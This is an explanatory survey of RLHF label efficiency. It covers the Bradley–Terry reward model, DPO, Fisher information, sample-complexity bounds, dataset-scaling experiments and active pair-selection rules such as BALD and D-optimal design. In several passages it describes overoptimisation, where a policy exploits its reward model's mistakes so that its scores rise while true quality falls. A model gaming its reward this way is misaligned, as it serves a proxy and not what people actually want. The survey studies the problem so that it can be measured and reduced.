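# How many human comparisons RLHF needs, and what choosing them actively saves and costs

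## What does RLHF ask people, and which costs are counted?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine learning model on people's judgements of its output. People pick the better of two answers, and training uses many such picks to produce a model whose answers people like more, so nobody has to write down a formula for a good answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two 2011 papers that independently proposed learning from preferences between behaviours. Later work usually cites a 2017 paper on control tasks by Christiano and colleagues as the modern starting point. RLHF was applied to language models afterwards, and they are now its best-known use.

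Human judgements are expensive. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on current practice, puts a smaller contract for such data at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Many new teams use only judgements from another AI model, and the mix of human and AI judgements behind the latest models is not public. The expense is a clear reason to ask how few human judgements are enough, and whether choosing the questions well reduces that number. The answer depends on what each paper counts, which varies.

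### From one prompt to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), follows one real example from PRISM, a dataset of human preferences. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One response gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The other gives the name Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions can change and a suggestion to check a recent source. A person preferred the second. A request to choose between two responses is called a *comparison*, or *query*. The person who chooses is the *labeller*, and the choice is the *label*. The two responses in PRISM came from different language models. In textbook RLHF, both come from the model about to be trained, but the example works the same way in either case.

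Labellers often do a bit more than this. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers held conversations with Anthropic's models. At each turn they saw two candidate replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and could mark how strongly they preferred it. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and treated the rest as binary choices, so each comparison used in training carried one bit.

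The next step is to fit a *reward model*, which gives every response a score. Developers commonly take a language model, remove its output layer and put in a layer that produces a single number. To connect scores with choices they assume the Bradley–Terry model: if the two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, a labeller prefers the first with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the collected labels as likely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Comparisons therefore can't show how good a response is in absolute terms.

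Then comes the training of the language model itself. In this setting it goes by the name *policy*, meaning a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The policy should earn a high reward, but the reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that chases it without restraint ends up exploiting its mistakes. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the *reference policy*, the model as it was before RLHF. The quantity to maximise is

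average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes its own responses than the reference policy does. The number β sets the strength of this KL penalty.

Suppose the two responses about South Africa are the only ones possible, the reference policy gives Zuma with probability 90% and Ramaphosa with 10%, and the reward model scores Ramaphosa higher by 1. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference odds of Ramaphosa by e^(1/β). His probability rises from 10% to only 23% with β = 1, but to 86% with β = 0.25 and nearly 100% with β = 0.1. In a real model nobody can list all the responses, so algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) approximate the best policy by sampling responses, scoring them with the reward model, and shifting the policy a little at a time.

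Direct preference optimization (DPO) cuts out the middle of this process. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran the formula for the best policy backwards. If the best policy follows from the rewards, then the rewards follow from the best policy, and the difference between two rewards is

r₁ − r₂ = β · [log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))],

with π for the policy's probabilities, π_ref for those of the reference policy, and y₁, y₂ for the two responses. The awkward normalising term, a sum over every possible response, is the same for both responses and cancels. In the example with β = 0.25, training made Ramaphosa 8.6 times likelier and cut Zuma to about 0.16 of its old probability; the two logarithms differ by 4, and a quarter of 4 is the reward gap of 1 that went in. So one can put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula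 and train on the labels directly, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. That saves computation. It doesn't by itself save labels, since DPO learns from the same comparisons as before.

### How much one answer tells

Fisher information measures how useful an answer is for estimating an unknown quantity, and it limits how precise any unbiased estimate can be. For the reward gap between two responses, one Bradley–Terry comparison has Fisher information p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person prefers the first response.

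| Reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | Information, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 |

It takes about fourteen comparisons with a gap of 4 to give as much information as a single tie, even though the label in a tie is a coin flip. This is because p(1 − p) is also the slope of the logistic curve, which measures how much the chance of winning changes with the gap. Widening a gap from 0 to 0.5 raises that chance from 50% to 62%, which a modest number of labels can detect, while widening it from 4 to 4.5 raises it only from 98.2% to 98.9%. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases its method for choosing comparisons on this intuition about near-ties. The intuition also makes the practice of Bai and colleagues look a little odd, since the weak preferences they threw out probably included many of the near-ties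 that are most informative under the formula.

All of this depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption, and some evidence from human labels supports it. Bai and colleagues checked how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scored response as the gap between the two scores varied. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the frequencies followed the logistic curve very closely. For one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, workers chose the higher-scored response slightly more often than the scores predicted. Because the check pools many workers, it doesn't show whether any single labeller behaves this way.

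Theorems usually summarize the curve with one number, κ, its smallest slope over all the reward differences that can occur. The logistic curve is flattest at the largest difference. If rewards never differ by more than 1, κ is 0.20; at 4 it is 0.018, and at 10 it is about 0.000045. A proof that uses κ alone treats every comparison as no more informative than the most lopsided one possible, which is why many guarantees look pessimistic when rewards have a wide range. Papers also define κ differently. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) uses κ for the inverse of this slope, so a maximum difference of 4 gives a κ of about 57.

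### Features, and what past comparisons leave uncertain

Theoretical work mostly uses a *linear reward model*, in which a list of numbers, the features, describes each response, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. This allows a label on one pair to give information about other pairs, which it couldn't do if every response had its own unrelated score. In a language model the features can be the output of a late layer, which has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. Our example uses only two features, accuracy and brevity. The Ramaphosa response has features (1, 0), the Zuma response has (0, 1), and the labellers' true weights, which the algorithm has to learn, are (2, 1). The rewards are therefore 2 and 1, a gap of 1.

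A comparison tests the *feature difference*, the vector z that separates the two responses. Here z = (1, −1). The reward gap is the weights multiplied by z, so fitting the reward model is ordinary logistic regression on these differences. A feature with the same value in both responses drops out. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). No number of comparisons between them will reveal the first weight, but that weight doesn't affect the choice between them.

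The *design matrix* Σ, used to keep track of what has already been asked, is the sum of zzᵀ over all past comparisons. Suppose labellers have compared nine pairs of responses that differed only in accuracy, with z = (1, 0), and one pair that differed only in brevity, with z = (0, 1). Then Σ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The *uncertainty about a pair* is √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), the length of its z measured by the inverse of Σ. It is 0.33 for a pair that differs only in accuracy, 1 for a pair that differs only in brevity, and 1.05 for the two responses about South Africa.

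Suppose there is money for one more label, which could go to either of two comparisons. A tenth comparison about accuracy would lower the uncertainty about accuracy from 0.33 to 0.32 and leave the uncertainty about brevity unchanged. Asking about the South African pair would lower the uncertainty about both brevity and that pair to 0.73. Σ depends only on which questions are asked, not on the answers, so an algorithm can calculate how much a label would reduce the uncertainty about a pair before deciding whether to buy it.

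The full information in a comparison is p(1 − p) · zzᵀ. Two identical responses make a perfect tie, which maximizes p(1 − p), but z is zero, so the label provides no information. Σ leaves out the factor p(1 − p), which depends on the unknown weights, and κ usually stands in for it. When past comparisons have missed some direction entirely, Σ has no inverse, so researchers add a small multiple of the identity matrix. Conventions vary. Zhu and colleagues average over the comparisons instead of summing, and the course slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* use the letter Σ for the inverse. The bigger worry is that real reward models are deep networks whose features shift during training, so any such matrix is a local approximation. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how good the approximation is.

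### Four costs

The first cost of RLHF is human comparisons, and *query complexity* is the number of them an algorithm needs to reach a stated quality. The second is prompts or, in games and robotics, episodes, which are complete runs of a task. An algorithm can use many of these without showing them to anyone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) counts a query only when its algorithm asks for a label. *Sample complexity* is the wider count that includes unlabelled data. The third cost is the responses sampled from the model, which take computing time whether or not a labeller reads them. The fourth is all other computation, such as fitting the reward model, inverting matrices, or searching for the next question.

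One algorithm can need far fewer labels than another without needing fewer samples. Suppose a model produces ten recognisable kinds of response to some prompt. Nine are common and mediocre, and the tenth is excellent but turns up once in a thousand samples. One algorithm draws two responses at a time and always asks a labeller to compare them, so it requests about 500 comparisons, on average, before the excellent kind appears. A second algorithm asks only when it meets a new kind, which the labeller compares with the best so far. It never needs more than nine comparisons, roughly a fiftieth as many, but it still has to draw about a thousand responses.

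Published algorithms differ in the same way. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count prompts, feedback queries and model samples separately, and compare two relatives of DPO. Online DPO samples a pair of responses from its current policy, gets feedback on it, updates, and repeats. Each round takes little computation, but in bad cases the number of labels has to grow with the *coverage coefficient*, the largest ratio of a response's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference policy. In the South African example with β = 0.25 this ratio is 8.6, but for a rare and excellent response it can be enormous. The other algorithm, XPO, adds a bonus for exploring, and the number of labels it needs does not depend on coverage. But the bonus makes each update a nonconvex optimisation problem, and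 Foster and colleagues knew of no method guaranteed to solve it in polynomial time. Counting only labels would make XPO look clearly better because it would leave out this computational difficulty.

One label can take more than one comparison. A popular recipe draws N responses, has a person or a model pick the best, and pairs it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, advise a larger N when labels are the bottleneck and a smaller N when generating responses is. With N = 16, each training pair uses sixteen responses instead of two, and a person comparing them two at a time needs fifteen comparisons to find the best. Whether a larger N saves human effort therefore depends on who or what picks the best response. In practice, that may well be a reward model or another language model.

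### What counts as good enough

"How many comparisons?" has no answer until someone fixes the quality they are meant to buy. Papers use at least four targets.

Some results bound the *error of the reward estimate*, the distance between the fitted weights and the true ones. Others bound the *reward lost by the final policy* compared with the best possible policy. A small error in the estimate does not guarantee a small loss of reward. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which the error of the standard estimate shrinks steadily as comparisons accumulate, but the policy that picks the highest-scored response still loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons it has learned from. This can happen because they measure the error through Σ, which gives little weight to directions that past comparisons hardly covered. A response that almost never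 appeared in the comparisons can have a badly inflated score with little effect on the measured error, and the policy may then pick that response.

Reward lost also has two versions, with and without the KL penalty. The policy that gives the Ramaphosa response 86% of the time is optimal with the penalty at β = 0.25. The same policy loses 0.14 without the penalty, because the best policy would then give that response every time.

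*Regret* adds up the reward lost in every round of learning, so bad responses along the way increase it even if the final policy is excellent. Wu and Sun count the loss from both responses in each pair. Ji and colleagues count only the loss from the first, reasoning that a user will take the better response anyway, and their algorithm draws the second uniformly at random. In the South African example, a random second response loses 0.5 per round on average, which over a thousand rounds adds 500 units of regret under Wu and Sun's definition and none under Ji and colleagues'.

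Experiments with language models mostly report a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a baseline's. The Bradley–Terry formula converts between win rates and reward gaps. A constant gap of 1 is a win rate of 73%, or about 174 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Win rates are more compressed than this conversion suggests. Against the reference policy in the example, the policy that answers well 86% of the time wins 68% of comparisons, and a policy that always answers well wins 71%, so a difference of three percentage points corresponds to the entire remaining loss of 0.14. Changing the baseline or the judge also changes all the percentages. A finding that half the labels were enough therefore means something different in a theorem about regret than in an experiment about win rates.

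### Who picks the pairs, and when

*Passive selection* collects labels for pairs as they come. *Active selection* uses earlier comparisons to pick pairs whose labels should be more informative. It can choose pairs from a large pool or decide, as each prompt arrives, whether a pair's label would be informative enough to justify collecting it.

RLHF methods also differ in where the responses come from. In *offline* RLHF, a fixed model produces the responses, people label them once, and training uses that batch. Developers typically use DPO this way. In *online* RLHF, people keep labelling the model's current responses as it trains. They do this because training leads the model to write responses unlike those its reward model learned from, and the reward model's scores are less reliable on such responses.

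People often confuse active methods with online ones, because both go back to the labellers with new questions. Online DPO is online but passive, because its pairs change as the policy changes but no step picks a pair for how informative its label would be. Choosing the most useful pairs from a fixed pool of responses is active but offline. XPO is both active and online.

Online methods also differ in how often they update. Many of those studied in theory update after every label. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) assumes large batches because updating a language model is expensive. Bai and colleagues retrained theirs roughly once a week on fresh human labels. With the six weekly deliveries that Lambert describes, an algorithm gets about five chances to use earlier answers to choose new questions, while a typical theorem allows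 thousands.

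## How many comparisons are enough when they are picked at random?

Random selection is the baseline for every method that chooses its questions. Theory gives a formula for how the number of labels needed grows under random selection. Developers have trained reward models on anything from a few thousand comparisons to tens of millions, and a few groups have measured how much the extra labels helped. Each additional label helps less than the one before, both in theory and in measurement, but the measured curves have a different shape from the predicted one.

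### How many answers settle one preference

If many people compare the same two responses, about half will pick the first when the two are equally good, and a fraction 1/2 + ε will when the first is slightly better. After n answers, the first response's votes should exceed n/2 by about nε, but chance alone moves the count by about √n/2 (one standard deviation) in either direction. The excess grows faster than the noise, so a real preference eventually stands out. The excess reaches two standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out luck, when nε = √n, or n = 1/ε².

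Telling a 60% preference from a tie therefore takes about 100 answers, and telling a 51% preference from a tie takes about 10,000. A small reward gap shifts the preference probability by only about a quarter of the gap's size, because the logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 at a tie. A reward gap of 0.1 shifts the probability by about 0.025, which takes about 1,600 answers to detect.

### From one pair to a reward model

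A linear reward model with d features has d weights to estimate instead of one gap. Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the usual fit, known as the maximum-likelihood estimate. Leaving out a small regularisation term, the error after n random comparisons is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

C · √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (κ²n)],

where κ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve and C is a constant whose value the theorem leaves open. The error here has a simple meaning. It is the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the predicted reward gap, taken over the pairs in the dataset.

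The formula comes from weighing noise against curvature. If the labels matched their probabilities exactly, the log-likelihood would be flat at the true weights. Real labels are random, so its slope there is off by roughly 1/√n in each of d directions, or √(d/n) altogether. The estimate drifts away from the truth until the curvature of the log-likelihood cancels this slope. That curvature is p(1 − p), which never falls below κ, so the drift is at most about √(d/n)/κ. Call the error we can tolerate ε, now measured in units of reward, and solve for n:

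n ≈ d / (κ²ε²).

With 100 features and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 160,000 comparisons if all responses have nearly the same reward, because κ is then close to its maximum of 0.25. That is 100 times the 1,600 answers needed for a single gap. If rewards can differ by 4, κ is 0.01766 and the formula gives about 32 million comparisons.

Most of this two-hundredfold jump is an artifact of the proof. A comparison with a reward gap of 4 carries about 14 times less information than a tie. The proof squares this factor, which gives about 200, because it combines the largest possible noise, which occurs at ties, with the smallest possible slope, which occurs at the most lopsided pairs, although no real comparison has both. Even a dataset of only pairs with a gap of 4 would need only about 14 times as many labels as a dataset of ties, or 2.3 million. For online learning from preferences, *On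 the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) gives an analysis that avoids the bad dependence on κ once the estimate is close enough to the truth.

For these reasons, the formula predicts the count poorly. For the 4,096 features of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it gives between 6.6 million and 1.3 billion comparisons, but developers have trained useful reward models on tens of thousands. This may be partly because far fewer than 4,096 features matter. Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful text usually occupy a small part of the available space. The formula is more useful for predicting how the count grows. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes twice as many.

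The growth in the number of comparisons needed also depends on the target. If the aim is only to put responses in the right order, an error matters only if it is larger than the gap between two responses. The number of labels needed then depends on the size of the gaps and on how well the comparisons connect the responses, a result that Pukdee and colleagues build on. A wide gap makes the order easy to learn, even though it makes the reward difference hard to measure. When the target includes the KL penalty, the number of comparisons can grow more slowly than 1/ε².

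### Why an accurate reward model can produce a bad policy

A small average error doesn't guarantee a good policy, as the four-response problem of Zhu and colleagues showed. Suppose labellers compared two responses, A and B, 10,000 times, and compared a third response, X, with A just once. A is the best of the three, and X is worse than A by 1, so X had a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If X won, maximum likelihood pushes its score as high as the limits on the weights allow, say to 4 above A. The estimated difference between X and A is then wrong by 5, but this affects only one of the 10,001 comparisons, so the root-mean-square error is about 0.05, half the target in the last calculation. A policy that picks the response with the highest score will choose X every time and get a reward 1 lower than A's.

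Zhu and colleagues repair this with *pessimism*. They lower each response's score by

(error bound) × (uncertainty about the pair formed by this response and a reference),

and train the policy on the lowered scores. The reference can be any fixed set of features, and they suggest the most common one in the data. Take A as the reference. With Σ averaged over the comparisons, the uncertainty about A and B is 1 and the uncertainty about A and X is 100. With an error bound of 0.1, X's score falls from 4 above A to 6 below it, and the policy picks A.

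The lowered score is the lowest reward consistent with the labels, so a lucky win no longer makes a response look attractive. The remaining risk is that pessimism undervalues the best policy, so the loss is at most proportional to the error bound times the uncertainty about the responses that policy would give. The data must therefore cover good responses but can be thin on bad ones. In the four-response problem, the pessimistic policy's loss does shrink, in proportion to 1/√n.

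Zhu and colleagues also prove that no other method has a better worst case, apart from constant factors. If the uncertainty about the best policy's responses is Λ, every method loses on the order of Λ√(d/n) on some problem. Doubling Λ therefore quadruples the number of labels needed to keep that loss the same. Pessimism also doesn't help a policy discover anything, because the same penalty would have kept the policy away from X even if X had been excellent.

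Developers can't apply this method directly to a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a practical alternative that works similarly, because it keeps the policy near the kinds of responses that labellers have compared. However, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found no measurable benefit from the penalty. They replaced the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model, so they knew the true reward of every response. Changing the strength of the penalty did not measurably improve the true reward at a given distance from the initial policy, and the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

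### Ranking several responses at once

Labellers can rank K responses instead of comparing two. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from 2022, OpenAI had labellers rank between four and nine. The usual assumption is that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, in which each response takes first place with probability proportional to e^reward, second place is chosen the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

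A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI trained on these pairs as if they were separate comparisons, but they overlap, since someone who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a ranking of four equally good responses has the same Fisher information as 3.8 separate comparisons, and a ranking of nine has the same as 12.3.

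Zhu and colleagues show that the estimate converges whether one fits the whole ranking or splits it into pairs, and that fitting the whole ranking is more precise when there is a lot of data. For limited data, their bound is worse for whole rankings than for pairs because it contains an extra factor that grows with K, which they attribute to a loose proof. Neither bound improves as K grows, so neither proves that rankings save labels. Rankings more clearly save reading, since a labeller reads four texts to rank four responses but nearly eight to make 3.8 separate comparisons. However, people struggle to compare many things at once, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation of no more than seven.

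### How many comparisons developers have used

Some published datasets are hundreds of times larger than others. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) collected about 65,000 human comparisons for a model that summarises Reddit posts, which took labellers thousands of hours. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned votes on a question-and-answer site into 15 million pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million.

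| Dataset or system | Year | Size | Who or what supplied the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summarisation model | 2020 | 64,832 comparisons | Hired labellers |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | About 33,000 prompts, 4 to 9 responses ranked for each | Hired labellers |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 2023 | About 1.4 million comparisons | Hired labellers |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | About 100,000 pairs, as used by Wang and colleagues | A GPT model |
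| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | About 7,000 pairs, as used by Wang and colleagues | Trained annotators |
| WorldPM | 2025 | 15 million pairs | Votes by StackExchange users |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 2025 | 26 million pairs | Mostly language models, guided by human-checked examples |

These numbers reflect what each group could afford or collect, not the minimum needed. The largest sets reached their size because nobody paid a person to label each pair. To find out how many comparisons are enough, someone has to train the same model on different amounts of data.

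### What more labels did for reward models

Stiennon and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with real human labels. They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on unseen human choices by about 1.1 percentage points, so eight times as many labels added a little over three points. Doubling model size raised accuracy by about 1.8 points. There was little room for improvement beyond that, because people disagree about summaries. Labellers matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, and the researchers matched each other's 73% of the time. A model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on all the data, came close to the accuracy of a single person.

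Gao and colleagues could test larger datasets because their gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs at almost no cost. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, they all improved with more data, and larger models generally improved faster. The improvement came from the extra labels and not merely from longer training. Four passes over the same data worked no better than one, but a single pass over four times as much data worked much better.

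More labels also reduced *overoptimisation*, in which a policy's true reward first rises and then falls as it trains against an imperfect reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen overoptimisation with human judges, and in their most heavily optimised policies the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for how overoptimisation varies with the size of the reward model, but its relationship to the number of labels was less regular.

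In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts against a fixed reward model. Scores on maths and coding tests rose quickly and then levelled off. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which measured its own offline curve up to 200,000 simulated labels, cites this result as evidence that much more preference data brings insignificant gains. The experiment doesn't support that reading, because the extra data were prompts, which needed no new human labels. The same caution applies to *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), where performance fell as the share of newly collected training prompts grew.

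Results kept improving as Hou and colleagues gave the reward model more data. They used 11,000 maths questions with up to 40 solutions each, all labelled as correct or incorrect. For the same total number of labelled solutions, adding new questions helped more than adding solutions to old ones. This suggests spreading labels over many prompts, although the finding may not carry over to human preferences, which are noisier than labels of correctness.

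### Does the measured curve follow the theory?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias published the most detailed curve so far in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026). They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 random comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each of 128 new prompts, a language model wrote 8,192 responses, and the trained reward model picked the best of N. They chose the N that gave the highest true reward, so that overoptimisation wouldn't distort the comparison between datasets.

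The gain over an average response grew roughly like √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it is exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the results, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80% for √M. With clean labels, the advantage of √(log M) over log M was clearer for the larger models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The pattern also held with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the clean ones.

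Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth by treating training as a search for the best of many random draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so even someone who knew the exact reward of each response could do no better than pick the best one. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 2M draws is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average, which comes to 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. The gain grows slowly because better responses are increasingly rare. A cap on how far the policy may move from the reference policy limits the gain in the same way, so a larger dataset justifies a looser cap, but the cap should grow only in proportion to log M.

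This argument assumes that the rewards of different responses are unrelated, whereas in the linear model every label gives information about every response. The experiment lies somewhere between the two. None of the labelled comparisons involved the 128 test prompts, so the reward models could succeed only by generalising from other prompts. The theory represents this generalisation with a single number, the share of known responses that would also suit a new prompt.

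The earlier formula, n ≈ d/(κ²ε²), gives a different curve, because if the error shrinks like 1/√M, the reward should climb towards a ceiling, and each doubling of the data should remove about 29% of the remaining shortfall. Aouad and colleagues didn't test this shape, since all four curves they compared rise without limit. It would probably have fitted badly, because the best curve of this kind accounts for only about 89% of the variation in ten points that are spaced as theirs were and lie exactly on a √(log M) curve. Stiennon and colleagues reported a steady gain of 1.1 points per doubling, which doesn't look like this shape either, though three doublings are too few to be sure.

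One plausible reason is that the formula assumes a fixed number of features, d. A large network can use additional labels to learn finer distinctions, so its effective d may grow with the dataset. The theory is more accurate about coverage. New prompts helped more than new solutions to old prompts, as one would expect if the main risk comes from responses unlike any that labellers have judged.

### When the quality of the labels matters more than their number

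The formula also assumes that all labels come from the same source and follow the same true reward. That assumption fails badly in the large datasets of 2025. Wang and colleagues trained the same model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and tested it on people's choices between chatbot responses. Training on Reddit votes gave 55% accuracy, which is not far above chance, while Quora gave 60% and StackExchange 63%.

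Wang and colleagues then trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs. The models kept getting better at spotting deliberately flawed answers, and the largest also kept improving on questions with a correct answer. More data didn't improve their predictions of subjective preferences, whether the test labels came from crowdworkers, trained annotators or GPT-4. The researchers suspect a conflict of tastes, in which the models relied less on length and formatting as training went on while some of the judges still rewarded long and elaborate answers. If so, the models were learning from the extra forum votes to predict the preferences of a different group from the judges.

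Forum votes can still reduce the number of paid labels needed. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs matched people's choices 64.8% of the time. Training it on the forum votes beforehand raised this to 66.7%, compared with 65.1% for a model trained only on 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) similarly found that a 2-billion-parameter model learned more from 20,000 human-labelled HelpSteer2 samples than from 240,000 GPT-labelled UltraFeedback samples. In both cases, the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

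Fewer labels can be better even when the pairs come from the same pool. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a tiny language model labelled pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data to train a larger one. Using only the 30% of labels about which the tiny model was most confident gave a score of 67.7, against 65.9 for all its labels and 64.4 for the original human ones. Confident labels tend to belong to lopsided pairs, which have the least Fisher information, so they presumably gave a better score because more of them were correct. The score depends on a reward model, though, and this may put the human labels at a disadvantage.

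Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who looked most closely at what cleaning does, found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to their initial data brought no improvement. After cleaning, about 290,000 pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. These pairs weren't a plain random sample of human judgements, because people had checked some of them, language models had relabelled others using human-checked examples as a guide, and the search for new pairs had concentrated on cases like those the current reward model got wrong.

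In separate tests of the steps, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. The improvement from people also depended on how they worked. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The same annotators raised it by 1.1 points when they had notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools to check the facts.

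## Which comparisons in a fixed pool teach the most?

A developer with a fixed pool already has the prompts and responses and lacks only the labels. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) puts typical pools at 1,000 to 100,000 prompts, with up to a few dozen responses to each. Ten thousand prompts with 20 responses each make 1.9 million possible pairs, far more than most budgets cover. Developers usually pick two responses to each prompt at random. An active algorithm instead scores the pairs and sends the highest-scoring ones to the labellers.

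Different scoring rules can select different pairs. Suppose an algorithm has estimated reward gaps from some earlier labels and must choose which of four pairs to label next. For each pair, it has an estimated gap and a standard error, which is the typical size of the error in that estimate.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Standard error | Answer entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) | Volume gain | Two standard errors minus gap |
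|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 0 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Close | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| Open | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| Lopsided | 4 | 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −1.0 |

A rule based on answer entropy picks Tie. Rules based on disagreement or volume pick Open, a rule based only on the standard error picks Lopsided, and the rule in the last column picks Close.

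### Is the labeller unsure, or the model?

The entropy of an answer is

−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p),

where p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. It is 1 bit when p is 50% and falls to zero as the answer becomes certain. Picking the highest entropy therefore means picking the estimated gap closest to zero, a rule often called uncertainty sampling. It needs only one fitted model and is very cheap.

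Entropy doesn't distinguish between two reasons a prediction can be near 50%, because it adds the labeller's noise to the model's uncertainty. In Tie, the algorithm already has a precise estimate of the gap, which is about zero. People will keep splitting evenly on that pair, so another label would change almost nothing. But a prediction can also be near 50% because no earlier label has any bearing on the pair, and then a label could teach a lot.

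An ensemble can separate them. Suppose a developer trains ten reward models on the same labels, starting each from different random weights. If all ten predict 50% for a pair, the labels have settled that people are split. If five predict 95% and five predict 5%, the average is still 50%, but the labels leave the matter open. The disagreement rule uses

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions.

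This is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the ten models that all predict 50%. For the divided ensemble it is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, because each model is fairly confident on its own. The difference is the mutual information between the answer and the reward model's weights, or how much the answer should narrow down the weights on average. The rule is called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) and goes back to *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) applies it to comparisons and estimates the score by sampling. The Stanford course slides describe the ideal question as one that the model is uncertain about but the person can answer clearly.

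The rule relies on the models in the ensemble disagreeing where they are wrong. Models with the same architecture and training data can all make the same mistake, and the rule then skips the pair that would correct it. Scoring pairs one at a time also ignores overlap, so the 50 highest-scoring pairs may be 50 versions of one question.

### Shrinking the whole uncertainty, or the worst of it

Optimal design accounts for the overlap. It uses the *Fisher information matrix*, the sum of p(1 − p) · zzᵀ over all comparisons asked so far. This is the design matrix Σ with each comparison weighted by how informative its label is. The reward weights that fit the labels well form an ellipsoid around the estimate, and its volume shrinks as the determinant of the Fisher information matrix grows. *D-optimal* design chooses comparisons to maximize that determinant.

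One more comparison raises the logarithm of the determinant by

log(1 + p(1 − p) · s²),

where s is the standard error of that pair's gap. This is the volume gain in the table. When s is small, the gain is about twice the disagreement (measured in natural units instead of bits), which is why both rules pick Open. Once an algorithm has asked about one direction several times, s shrinks for every pair that tests it, and the algorithm moves on to something else.

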